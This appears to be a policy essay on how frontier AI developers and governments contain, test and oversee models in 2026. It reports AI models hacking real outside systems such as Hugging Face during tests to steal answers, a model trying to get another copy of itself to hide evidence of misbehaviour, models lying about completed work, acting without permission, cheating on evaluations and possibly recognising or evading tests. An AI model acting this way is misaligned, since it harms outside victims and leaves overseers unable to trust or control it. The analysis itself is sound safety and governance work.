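The 35 seconds start only after a person or an automatic monitor decides to stop the job. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) set a target of issuing an alert within 30 minutes of the company's monitors detecting something worrying. If staff couldn't establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm, they were expected to pause the work. A capable model could do a lot of damage in an hour. The monitoring also adds about 20% to the computing power needed for the work it covers.

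An outsider could hardly have built all this, because thousands of OpenAI researchers construct and alter the training environments. But outsiders did see roughly what needed doing. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026) reports that an anonymous OpenAI security engineer complained about the replies to posts on X in September. Almost every post drew five to ten comments telling the company simply to take its models off the internet, which the engineer thought showed how little the public understood about training. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, also doubted that cutting data centres off would be worth the trouble for a company acting alone. In October OpenAI announced that it would train its most advanced models without live internet access. Its engineers knew how to make this work, and built a large indexed archive of web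 pages for the models to use instead.

Governments can help most in deciding who gets access to a model. The developer's systems have to enforce that decision, but choosing the users doesn't require the model's weights. IT Magazine's *OpenAI verschärft Sicherheitskonzept für eigene KI-Modelle* reported that by December 2025 OpenAI was planning a "trusted access" programme that would give security professionals graded rights for defensive work. A government may know better than a developer which hospitals and power grids most need early access, and the White House has already asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a list of approved partners.

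Access limits could eventually apply to specific knowledge within a model. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* describes research on confining dangerous knowledge to separate modules that can be switched on or off. A vetted laboratory could then use a model with its pathogen module switched on, while everyone else used it with the module off. Only the developer could set this up, because the modules would have to be built in during the model's original training.

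### Where customers' interests stop

Much of this work is good for business. Customers want a model that follows instructions and doesn't wreck their files, and no company wants a rival to steal its weights. Blocking distillation protects a company's trade secrets as well as the public. Safety can also help with hiring. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asks recruits who came because of some responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down why. He says these companies almost always become more interested in the practice, and that customers sometimes have a similar effect. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi likes the idea but suspects that some candidates may name a safety practice to fit in at Anthropic.

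For rare catastrophes such as a biological attack, however, a company that cared only about profit would set its filters too loosely. A strict biology filter annoys paying scientists every day, while the attack it might prevent may never come and would mostly hurt people who aren't customers. Anthropic seems to have done better. Amodei lists "crazy aggressive bio filtering" among the company's responsible choices, and thezvi, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, agrees that these choices came at substantial cost, though in several cases other considerations may have left Anthropic little choice. It is good that the company accepted the cost, but a competitor with a looser filter could take the customers it lost.

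When models learn to please their graders, companies have good commercial reason to train away crude cheating, because programmers notice when a model fakes a result. But a model that behaves well whenever it expects a grade will do well on safety tests and on the benchmarks that help to sell it. Højmark and colleagues warn that training against misbehaviour may only teach such a model more about what earns a reward. Customers can't easily tell it from a model that behaves well all the time, and the reinforcement learning that causes the problem also makes models more capable. A company therefore has little commercial reason to look for this fault until it causes an embarrassing accident.

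The share of its resources that a company spends on safety would be a useful sign of how it weighs these interests, but the figures from 2025 and 2026 are incomplete. OpenAI's 20% is a share of the work it monitors, not of all its computing power. Mathur reports that Anthropic moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security projects and then announced that more than 100 others would follow, but without the total number of staff, we can't calculate a share. Shallow Review's *Reverse engineering* estimates that the field trying to reverse-engineer how models work has the equivalent of 100 to 200 full-time researchers. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* puts Google DeepMind's spending in 2024 at £1.3 billion, excluding most of its computing costs, but that covers all of the company's work. A government could fill this gap by requiring developers to report the share they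 spend on safety.

### What governments have contributed

Governments are most useful to designers when they know something that companies can't lawfully find out. For example, much of the information that would help a developer tell a student's question about nuclear physics from a bomb-maker's is classified. Anthropic therefore worked with the US National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the American nuclear arsenal, on a classifier, a program that sorts conversations into harmless and concerning ones. The agency supplied signs of a concerning conversation, and Anthropic used them to build the classifier.

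In August 2025 Anthropic reported that the classifier was 96% accurate in preliminary tests. It flagged 94.8% of the artificial questions about weapons and none of the harmless ones. Real conversations are messier, so it may well do worse in use. Neither Anthropic nor the agency could have built it alone, because the agency had the secrets and Anthropic had the model and its users.

Britain has mainly contributed money. In July 2025 UK AISI launched the Alignment Project, a £15 million fund for alignment research, with partners including Anthropic and Amazon Web Services. The fund is little more than 1% of what Google DeepMind spent in 2024. A fund of this size can pay for ideas that companies neglect and train people who might later work for a regulator, but developers will decide whether to use the results.

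For training, then, the state should mostly set goals and limits for safe design and leave the methods to companies. A law written in early 2025 might sensibly have required developers to train their models on examples of refusing to do harm. In Kutasov and colleagues' experiments, that method left misbehaviour at 15%, while an odder one that nobody would have written into a law reduced it to about 1%.

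Goals for training are hard to write, however. If the law required a low score on a known test, a company could train on the test, as Anthropic did with Sonnet 4.5, and the test would no longer detect the wider problem. A regulator would have to keep its tests secret or regulate methods after all, by forbidding companies to train on the tests officials use to judge them.

The case for leaving methods to companies is weaker for containment. A law could require frontier training to run without live internet access, with a working stop switch and monitoring of every job that uses tools, and an inspector could check all three. Companies don't always take such steps on their own. Before the summer of 2026, OpenAI's monitoring did not cover all the training runs that used tools. A legal minimum for all companies would also partly answer Adler's objection about a company acting alone. The details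 would still go out of date quickly, so it would be wiser for the law to require that a model can't reach the internet than to specify a particular kind of sandbox.

OpenAI itself wants some binding rules. Its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* asks governments to require developers, and the companies that host and sell models, to secure the systems they control. This requirement would set a goal without prescribing a method. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with Californian and European law, already works in roughly this way. The law names the risks, and OpenAI describes how it will assess and reduce them. But those processes cover released models and, only in some cases, models used inside the company, even though OpenAI trusts a model's behaviour least during training.

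Safety cases could fill that gap. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It acknowledges that the arguments will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants. A developer could still choose its methods but would have to defend them. OpenAI's own committees may review such judgements now. The state would need its own experts in model training to take over that review.

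## How good is companies' own testing before release?

Developers can't yet rely on training to produce the model they intended, so they test the result. Outsiders help with some of these tests, but companies do most of the testing. Anthropic, for example, ran most of its evaluations of Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 in-house.

### From a threat to a decision

A company starts its testing with a threat from its safety framework. For example, Anthropic's framework includes the threat that a model could significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make a known biological or chemical weapon. Nobody can test that directly, so testers ask where such a person would get stuck and write tasks that approximate those steps. OpenAI suspects that a novice's main obstacle is practical laboratory skill, so it asks models to work out why an experiment failed.

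The testers then try to get the best performance they can from the model, a process called elicitation. They give it search and software tools, study its failures and rewrite their prompts. They often use a "helpful-only" version, which lacks the safeguards that make a model refuse dangerous requests. The score is still a lower bound on what the model can do, as OpenAI acknowledges, because someone with a better prompt or more computing time might get better results.

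Next, the company compares the score with a threshold, which is often how well human experts did on the same questions. If the model reaches the threshold, the company needs strong safeguards and has to test them too. A safeguard that works nearly every time may not be enough, because attackers can keep trying. In OpenAI's tests of malicious instructions hidden in material that a model reads, the rate of successful defence rose from 96.23% to 99.79% with GPT-6 Astra. If every attempt were independent, the chance of resisting all of 100 attempts would be 2% at the lower rate and 81% at the higher one.

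Finally, someone has to judge what the results mean. At Anthropic, specialists write up their findings, colleagues comment on them, and a Responsible Scaling Officer decides how the findings change the company's assessment of the risk.

### One test, from score to decision

One of the tests behind Astra's High rating in biology is TroubleshootingBench. Scientists with PhDs wrote down 52 laboratory procedures they had used, and wrote three questions about each. Each question introduced a realistic mistake, described the failed result and asked what had gone wrong. The procedures are not available online, so a model can't just remember the answers. Twelve other experts took the test, and OpenAI used their 80th-percentile score, 36.4%, as its threshold. Astra scored 48.44%.

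Astra's safety training also made it refuse some questions, which could hide its capabilities. OpenAI therefore calculated a second score that counts every refusal as a correct answer. On TroubleshootingBench, that score was 63.46%, so Astra must have refused about 15% of the questions. OpenAI did the same for three similar tests.

| Test | Threshold | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
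|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting, some with images | 31% | 55.78% | 63.11% |
| Errors in well-known published procedures | 54% | 41.36% | 45.37% |
| Obscure practical knowledge, multiple choice | 80% | 63.33% | 90.00% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 36.4% | 48.44% | 63.46% |

OpenAI concluded that Astra had passed three of the four thresholds and that, as a precaution, it should treat the model as High. The third pass was on a 60-question multiple-choice test with a threshold of 48. Astra answered 38 questions correctly and refused 16, so it passed only because OpenAI counted its refusals as correct. This cautious choice worked against OpenAI's commercial interest.

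The thresholds are rough. With twelve experts, the 80th percentile is about the third-best score, so replacing one or two people could have moved it noticeably. Oddly, Astra beat the experts on unpublished procedures but not on published ones, which should be easier for a model that learned from the internet. Different groups of experts set the two thresholds, which may fully explain this result.

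A more serious problem is that OpenAI's High level is about help to novices, while the tests compare the model with experts. A model could answer an expert's question well and still fail a novice who doesn't know what to ask. Anthropic's testers saw something like this with Mythos 5.1, where users who knew how to challenge its advice tended to catch its errors, while other users carried them forward. A good written answer also doesn't show that anyone could do the work in a laboratory, and OpenAI accepts that laboratory studies might change its conclusion.

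Anthropic has tried to measure the danger more directly by testing people who use a model. In a trial of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic gave 12 biologists 16 hours to write a complete procedure for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Graders checked each procedure for 18 mistakes, any one of which would make it fail. Anthropic would have considered an average below 1.8 mistakes notable, and the group averaged 4.3. Biologists using the older Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6, and those using its successor, Opus 4.6, averaged 6.6. Opus 4.6, the better of those two models, probably didn't make people worse at the task. The groups had only about ten people each and worked under slightly different conditions, so a difference of one mistake means little.

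If OpenAI was wrong to rate Astra High, the main harm is that some biologists will find the model annoyingly cautious. Wrongly concluding that a model is below a threshold would be much worse. OpenAI also ran four tests for its Critical level in biology, which covers help with creating highly dangerous new threats. Astra passed none of them, so OpenAI decided that High safeguards were enough. Three of the tests were new, and OpenAI set their thresholds partly by surveying 14 outside experts. It calls those thresholds preliminary and expects to change them. On the fourth test, Astra scored 0.528 against a threshold of 0.600, which is also preliminary. OpenAI's conclusion may well be right, but these tests don't justify much confidence in it.

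### What a company can do from the inside

A company can start testing long before outsiders know that a model exists. Early signs during the training of Mythos Preview suggested that it would be very capable, so Anthropic reviewed its behaviour for 24 hours before letting staff use it widely. That wider use began on 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced the model. During those six weeks, Anthropic discovered how good the model was at hacking and chose a different kind of release.

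Companies also have the helpful-only versions of their models. Astra, for example, refused more than a quarter of the multiple-choice questions on obscure practical knowledge, so someone who tested only the public version would have to guess how many of them it could have answered correctly. Outsiders can test a helpful-only version only if the company chooses to share it, as OpenAI did with SecureBio.

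Testing a model repeatedly during training also has advantages. Anthropic tests several snapshots and, for its automated biology tests, reports the highest score, so one weak version is less likely to mislead it. Testing unfinished versions can also expose faults in the test. In one of OpenAI's tests, a model had to identify which of five candidate proteins would bind to a target, without being told how many would. Staff reading the transcripts saw that some versions had inferred there was only one, because a variable name in the test environment included "single_true". With that information, a model could guess correctly a fifth of the time. OpenAI is retiring the test.

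Companies can also replace a weak test quickly. Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, a public test of whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI suspected that some of the flaws had appeared in Astra's training data. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given and instead used a different one it recalled from training. OpenAI then built a version of the test that used only flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. Astra still did much better than its predecessor and found two previously unknown flaws.

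### Tests that changed a release

Anthropic's restriction of Mythos Preview in April 2026 is the clearest case of a company acting on its own tests. The model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers without human help. According to Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026), it found thousands of flaws, including a 27-year-old one in the OpenBSD operating system, and produced 181 usable attacks on Firefox. Anthropic decided not to sell the model to the public and gave access only to about 50 organisations, such as Microsoft, Apple and other suppliers of critical infrastructure, so they could find and repair flaws in their software before attackers had a similar tool.

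Anthropic's tests found a danger in time for the company to hold back the model, but Anthropic noted that its safety framework had not required it to do so.

The restriction also didn't last long. *Behold Mythos!* reports that in June, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 to selected partners and the more heavily safeguarded Claude Fable 5 to paying customers. Anthropic found Mythos 5 modestly better at hacking than Mythos Preview. The company had therefore gained about two months in which its partners could repair software and its own staff could build safeguards. The delay was a real benefit, though a smaller one than the phrase "too dangerous to release" suggests.

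In September 2026, OpenAI dropped GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October, according to Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*. The model was better than its predecessors at completing difficult tasks without help. But in internal tests it wasn't always honest about what it had and hadn't done. It also went ahead without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when this might be unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model didn't quite meet the company's bar.

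Jain also described a trade-off, because a model that is too careful about staying within its instructions may give up when it meets an obstacle, and customers don't want that either. OpenAI gave up a lot here, since it made the announcement the day before its annual developer conference, where it often launches products. But its models had been in the news all summer for breaking into other people's systems, so it had unusually strong reasons to be careful and might not do the same in a quieter year.

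### Where company tests fall short

Companies keep running out of tests that are hard enough for their models. Anthropic used to give models a set of AI research tasks, and treated failure as evidence that a model couldn't greatly speed up AI development. One task was to make code run faster, and Anthropic equated a 200-fold speedup with eight hours of human work. Mythos Preview achieved a 399-fold speedup. It beat the threshold for top human performance on every task, so Anthropic could no longer use the set to rule out that a model could greatly speed up AI development.

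By September, Anthropic had stopped running these tasks. It now relies mostly on its staff's experience of working with a model and on measures of how fast its research is progressing, many of which it keeps secret. Anthropic's researchers are probably right that Mythos 5.1 can't yet replace them, because they see its mistakes every day. But outsiders can't repeat their assessment, and the company says its own confidence has fallen. The shortage of good tests extends beyond Anthropic. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds that tests have improved in recent years but that far too few good ones are widely used.

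Testers are also short of time. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) found that outside evaluators often get little of it. A company's own testers can start earlier, but some of their tests are slow. Anthropic ran the human trials of Mythos Preview on an earlier snapshot because the trials took too long to run on the final one. It used automated tests to check that the two versions had similar abilities, so this was a reasonable compromise, but the biologists in the trials never used the model that Anthropic released. Anthropic also admitted that, late in the process, it discovered oversights that had put it at risk of underestimating the model. With Mythos Preview in April, Mythos 5 in June and Mythos 5.1 in September, its testers had little time to improve their methods between models.

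Models that recognise when they are being tested are harder to deal with. OpenAI counts how often Astra's written reasoning discusses how it will be graded or monitored, and how often the model acts on that reasoning in ways that defeat the purpose of the test. A week after release, OpenAI revised its system card to stress that the counts cover only what Astra writes down. A model that recognised a test but didn't write that down would look the same as one that hadn't noticed. This matters most for tests of behaviour. In a test of ability, a model has to do the task to get a high score, so the only danger is that it does badly on purpose.

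Using real work in tests should help, because it presumably looks less like a test, though it also contains fewer temptations to misbehave. OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 tasks that its staff had given to its coding agent, and its monitors flagged Astra for serious misbehaviour about half as often as its predecessor.

Companies also have a conflict of interest, because they sell the models they grade. The evidence on whether this affects their testing is mixed. OpenAI gave Astra credit for questions it had refused, and rated it Critical for hacking. Both companies have delayed, restricted or cancelled releases. There is little sign of crude cheating, but results often need interpretation, and a company can interpret them in its own favour without being dishonest.

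One of Anthropic's tests measures how well a model can run an online influence campaign on its own. The helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 scored within the range that Anthropic associates with its threshold for harmful manipulation. The company classed the result as inconclusive because the test seemed to have become too easy and its targets were simulated people. Both objections are fair, but Anthropic could have seen before the test that the targets were simulated. A threshold has little effect if the company discounts it when a model reaches it.

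Anthropic has also changed the definition of a threshold as its models approached it. In April, the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons covered any model that could "significantly help" attackers, such as moderately resourced teams with expert support, to make them. Anthropic conceded that on a very literal reading Mythos Preview and many other models already did this, and said it would probably revise the wording to match what it had meant. In June, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 was below the threshold, but said this was much less clear than before. It thought the model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. By September, the definition required a model to substitute for the rare experts such a project would otherwise have to recruit, and Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 could not.

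The new definition is clearer, and Anthropic was open about the problem with the old one. The company also gave Mythos 5 and 5.1 stricter biology safeguards than its weaker models, so the change may have made little practical difference. Still, a company shouldn't be the only judge of whether its own threshold was too low, particularly when its models are about to cross it.

*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside review, agrees that the model probably falls short of the threshold for new weapons. But it notes that this conclusion depends heavily on the opinions of perhaps fewer than ten experts, only three of whom rated the model's help with chemical weapons. According to the review, Anthropic also probably didn't get the model's best performance in a test that involved designing RNA sequences. Human participants had two or three hours, which would cost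 several hundred dollars in wages, while the model was limited to about $50 of output, far less than a determined attacker might spend.

The review's main complaint is that Anthropic disclosed no independent check of its conclusion. Outside experts took part in the tests and graded some of the answers, but apparently nobody outside the company looked at all the evidence, including the unpublished parts, and assessed whether it supported the decision. Adding such a check would be an easy improvement, since the reviewer wouldn't have to repeat the tests.

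### When a test harms someone else

In the summer of 2026, companies' hacking tests began to do damage outside the companies. The first known victim was Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported that an AI agent system had broken into part of its production systems and reached some internal datasets and several of the company's credentials. Hugging Face found no evidence that the system had altered any public models or datasets, but was still checking whether it had reached customers' data. The attack took place over a weekend, and Hugging Face later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

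Hugging Face didn't know whose model had attacked it. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) said the attackers were its own models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype that it had never intended to release. The models broke into Hugging Face during a hacking test to steal the answers. They also got into one account on each of four other services. OpenAI's security team noticed strange activity on its own side, but by the time the two companies spoke, Hugging Face had already detected the attack and begun to contain it.

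OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review more than 141,000 of its own hacking tests, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which models had broken into the real systems of three organisations. The models were Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal research model. One got into a live database and another published a malicious software package, according to CRN's *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack*. Anthropic found these cases only because it searched for them after OpenAI's accident.

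Meta's case became public through the press when Mann reported, in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, that Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 had breached another company and changed its internal systems. Meta confirmed a breach the same day, 5 August, but did not name the company. In a letter to Meta, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) described the incidents at the three developers as the first publicly confirmed cases of frontier models attacking real people and companies on their own.

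The causes differed. OpenAI's models got past barriers meant to keep them off the internet. Anthropic and Meta had both used Irregular, the security company that also tested Astra, and in both cases someone had left the test environment connected to the internet by mistake. Irregular said the two companies' incidents came from exactly the same problem and involved no sophisticated escape, according to The News' *Meta says AI hacked company after evaluation misconfiguration*. Hiring a specialist firm to run a dangerous test therefore doesn't make the test safe, and a mistake at a firm that works for several developers can affect all of them.

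In September, it emerged that OpenAI's agents had also inappropriately accessed websites of US federal agencies and an Australian government portal for health statistics, according to Khaleej Times' *OpenAI cancels release of newest model due to safety concerns* (2026). OpenAI apologised to Australia and admitted that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, conceded that the company had not disclosed incidents as fast as it would have liked, according to Boston 25 News' *OpenAI halts release of new artificial intelligence model amid safety concerns* (2026).

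The same conditions make these tests both informative and dangerous. To find out the most a model can do, testers take the newest and least understood version, weaken its safeguards, give it plenty of computing power and tell it to break into something. Only containment then protects everyone else. Leaving the safeguards on would be safer, but testers would learn much less about what a thief or a clever attacker could do with the model. The Hugging Face intrusion was better evidence of the models' hacking ability than any score on the test they were trying to cheat.

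Such harm from testing falls on people outside the company. It can happen months before release, or with a model that the company never means to release, so a rule that applies only at launch would not cover it. Companies have tightened their procedures since July. The test that OpenAI's models cheated on, for example, now stays offline throughout each run. Anthropic has also raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". But during external testing before its September release, Mythos 5.1 read files outside its test environment, in what Anthropic called a low-severity incident.

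Legal minimum standards for containment should therefore cover tests as well as training, including tests run by contractors. They should also require a company to check its test records promptly for break-ins and to tell any victims at once. Anthropic's review shows that a company can do this checking, but companies shouldn't wait for a rival's accident before they start.

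## What can outside and government testers find that companies cannot?

A company's own testers know its models better than anyone, but they work for the business that sells those models and don't have internal access to a competitor's. Government bodies, non-profit evaluators and rival developers also test frontier models, on very different terms.

| Tester | Access | Who pays | What it can publish | Power to delay a release |
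|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | What developers agree to, sometimes before release and with filters off | British taxpayers | Its own findings, which it publishes often | None |
| CAISI | What developers agree to, often before release and with safeguards off | American taxpayers | Very little since June 2026 | None of its own |
| US intelligence agencies | Up to 30 days before release, if the developer volunteers | American taxpayers | Little, since their tests are classified | None under the June 2026 order |
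| Non-profit evaluators | What the developer grants | Donors or developers | What their agreement with the developer allows | None |
| Rival developers | Usually only the public product | Themselves | Their own findings | None |

Voluntary access can still be extensive. In May 2026 CAISI said that it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, and that developers often supplied versions with reduced or no safeguards.

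### The same models in different hands

Outsiders have been especially useful at breaking safeguards because they start with different ideas from the company's staff, who tend to try the attacks they had in mind when they built the defence. The AI Security Institute, working jointly with OpenAI and Anthropic on biological risks, found dozens of vulnerabilities, including new universal jailbreaks (general methods of getting past a model's safeguards).

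The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* covers two years of testing and finds that every system remained vulnerable to some kind of bypass, though some were much harder to break than others. For certain malicious requests, the AI Security Institute found a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to break two models released six months apart. Customers would struggle to make this comparison from system cards, because each company attacks its own model in its own way.

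Outside testing of Mythos Preview's hacking ability largely supported the findings of Anthropic's own tests, which had already led the company to hold the model back. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* began with exercises in which a model must break into a system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of attempts at expert-level exercises, none of which any model could complete before April 2025.

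The institute then tested Mythos Preview on The Last Ones, a simulated company network where an attacker has to complete 32 steps, from scouting the network to taking all of it over. The institute estimates that this would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview finished in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average. No earlier model had finished, and the next best, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps.

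The institute tested Mythos Preview on a network with no defenders and did not penalize it for setting off alarms. The institute therefore concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had been given access. It couldn't say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended network.

That caution is useful because a company can gain from making its model sound dangerous. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official quoted in Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape*, thinks the labs have good reasons for their alarms but also an economic incentive to advertise what their models can do. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) notes the sceptics' point that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of hacking benchmarks. UK AISI tested both models and reported that GPT-5.5 was the second to complete one of its simulated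 attacks from start to finish. Mythos Preview's abilities were therefore real, but OpenAI soon had a model with similar ones.

GPT-6 Astra misbehaved less than its predecessor in OpenAI's simulations of staff coding tasks, but in UK AISI's hacking simulations it carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models did. These attacks plant malicious code in software that other people will install.

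Both results can be right, because the coding tasks offered few temptations. But someone who saw only OpenAI's result would have thought the new model was simply better behaved.

An outsider can also run the same test on several companies' models. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that UK AISI found models cheating in its hacking tests, for example by looking up solutions online or attacking computers outside the exercise. More capable models were not clearly more likely to cheat. The institute thinks the differences in cheating depend substantially on how each developer trained its model. A developer that tested only its own models could not have separated the effect of its training methods from that of greater ability.

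The same approach works on Chinese models whose weights anyone can download. UK AISI found that two of them, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. UK AISI and CAISI also found that a third, Kimi K3, trailed the leading American models. OpenAI could have run a test like this, but readers would have wondered whether it was underrating a competitor.

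For METR's assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI shared reports of incidents inside the company, including attempts by a model to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR (2026) warned that if a future model misbehaved much less, it might only have learned to evade detection. More tests before release would not rule this out, and testers would need deep access to the company's internal systems to do so. In October 2026, METR reported that outsiders with deep access to OpenAI's internal monitoring had found gaps that staff had not closed.

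Rival developers have the skill and computing power to test each other's models, and a strong motive to find flaws. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models and published the results. Such exchanges can expose blind spots, because each company brings tests that the other didn't design its training around. But they are a poor basis for a permanent system, because neither company has much reason to show a competitor an unreleased model, and either can stop whenever the results become embarrassing.

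### What only a state has

The government's clearest advantage is classified knowledge. Anthropic's nuclear classifier depended on it, and so does any serious test of what a model knows about nuclear weapons. CAISI, which is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), can draw on specialists from across the government through a taskforce described in NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. The taskforce's members come from the defence, energy and homeland security departments, the National Institutes of Health and the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks codes and protects government networks.

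CAISI's agreements with developers give these specialists a place to work by allowing testing in classified settings. There, officials can ask a model questions that they couldn't lawfully ask it on a company's computers.

Secrecy also stops companies from training on the tests. But nobody outside can check whether a secret test is any good, and the developer may not learn enough from the result to fix the model. A government could get some of the benefits of both secrecy and openness by publishing its methods and keeping the questions secret.

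Finally, a legislature could require developers to hand over a model before release, along with the version without safeguards. UK AISI and CAISI had no power to compel this in 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* notes that CAISI also lacks permanent legal standing, so an administration could presumably close it without asking Congress.

### Where government testers fall short

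CAISI has a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of UK AISI's, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. That is very little for tests that need long runs. UK AISI let each attempt at The Last Ones use up to 100 million tokens, and Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the limit. A tester who can't afford long runs will tend to report that a model is less dangerous than it is.

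The best candidates for jobs at CAISI often come from the companies it tests, and this has already caused trouble. Collin Burns, who had worked at Anthropic and OpenAI, gave up Anthropic shares and moved across the country to lead the centre. Officials pushed Burns out after four days. The White House was worried about Burns's ties to Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the administration, according to a Washington Post report cited by Tom's Hardware. The next director resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has also served as acting director since then.

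A tester that depends on politicians may also lose its freedom to publish. In June 2026 administration officials told CAISI to pause its public reports while they put a new executive order into effect, according to a Wall Street Journal story summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, was among those who objected. He wrote a letter asking the White House to let CAISI publish where possible, and argued that its work on security flaws in DeepSeek's models had helped American businesses avoid unsafe products (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

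By November the centre had still not resumed. It also had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* reports a plan for three of the centre's senior officials to answer to two presidential advisers. A White House official attributed the plan to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. Critics quoted by the Associated Press fear that officials could now alter or mute the centre's findings to please the industry, while others think the centre might gain influence and money, and both could happen.

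UK AISI has had steadier leadership and publishes far more, but it too depends on developers for access to models. Anthropic was free to withhold Mythos 5.1 from it before release. When the institute does get a model, its result applies only to the version supplied. A month after its first report on Mythos Preview, it reported that a newer version had finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, up from three. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that the newer version also completed Cooling Tower, an exercise involving industrial equipment that the first version had failed, in three of ten attempts. With so few attempts, the improvement on The Last Ones could be luck, though the success on Cooling Tower is harder to explain that way.

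Government testers can cause accidents too. In August 2026 UK AISI disclosed that models had taken unauthorised action against real people and organisations during its hacking tests. *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that the institute reviewed 122 test runs and found 19 actions outside the permitted limits across ten of them. In the worst case, a model tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. The institute had given the models internet access and turned off the filters against hacking. It has since tightened its security and says that more work remains. A law on containment should therefore bind government laboratories as well as companies.

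### The American order of June 2026

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that gave the US government a more formal role in testing. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) assigns the job of building the testing system to the Treasury, the NSA, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects civilian networks.

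The agencies must first develop a classified way to measure how good a model is at hacking. The NSA's director then decides, after consulting other officials, which models are dangerous enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer may ask whether its model is covered. If it is, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", and may work with officials to choose those partners. This is meant to give hospitals, banks and power companies time to repair their software before everyone else gets the model.

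Every step is voluntary for the developer. The order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence or permit. Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026) reports that the administration considered mandatory reviews but dropped them, and quotes Trump as saying he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China. An earlier draft allowed the government up to 90 days. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) reports that some people in the industry wanted 14 days.

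Thirty days is ten times as long as Apollo Research had with Astra. It is also a real burden on a developer, especially one whose rival has not volunteered to do the same.

The choice of agencies made sense for hacking, where the NSA has unusual expertise. But the order's benchmark doesn't cover biological weapons or models that escape control. The order also never mentions CAISI, which had been testing for hacking, biological and chemical risks. The agencies only have to consult the Commerce Department through NIST. A month before the order, CAISI announced its new testing agreements, then had to take the announcement down while the White House worked on the order, a source told Axios. CAISI has since gained some role in the system, according to CNA.

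The order also gives the NSA the largest role in setting the standard and the final say on which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that nobody outside the agency can catch its mistakes. It adds that the order has no criteria for who may be a trusted partner.

The agencies finished the detailed framework by the deadline at the start of August, but the White House did not publish it. An official quoted in Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) argued that the government needn't broadcast a document just because it isn't classified. The same official said the administration was talking to many more companies than Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which had all commented on a draft. In *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, Forlini (2026) reports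 that Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the secrecy "baffling". The framework was still secret on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

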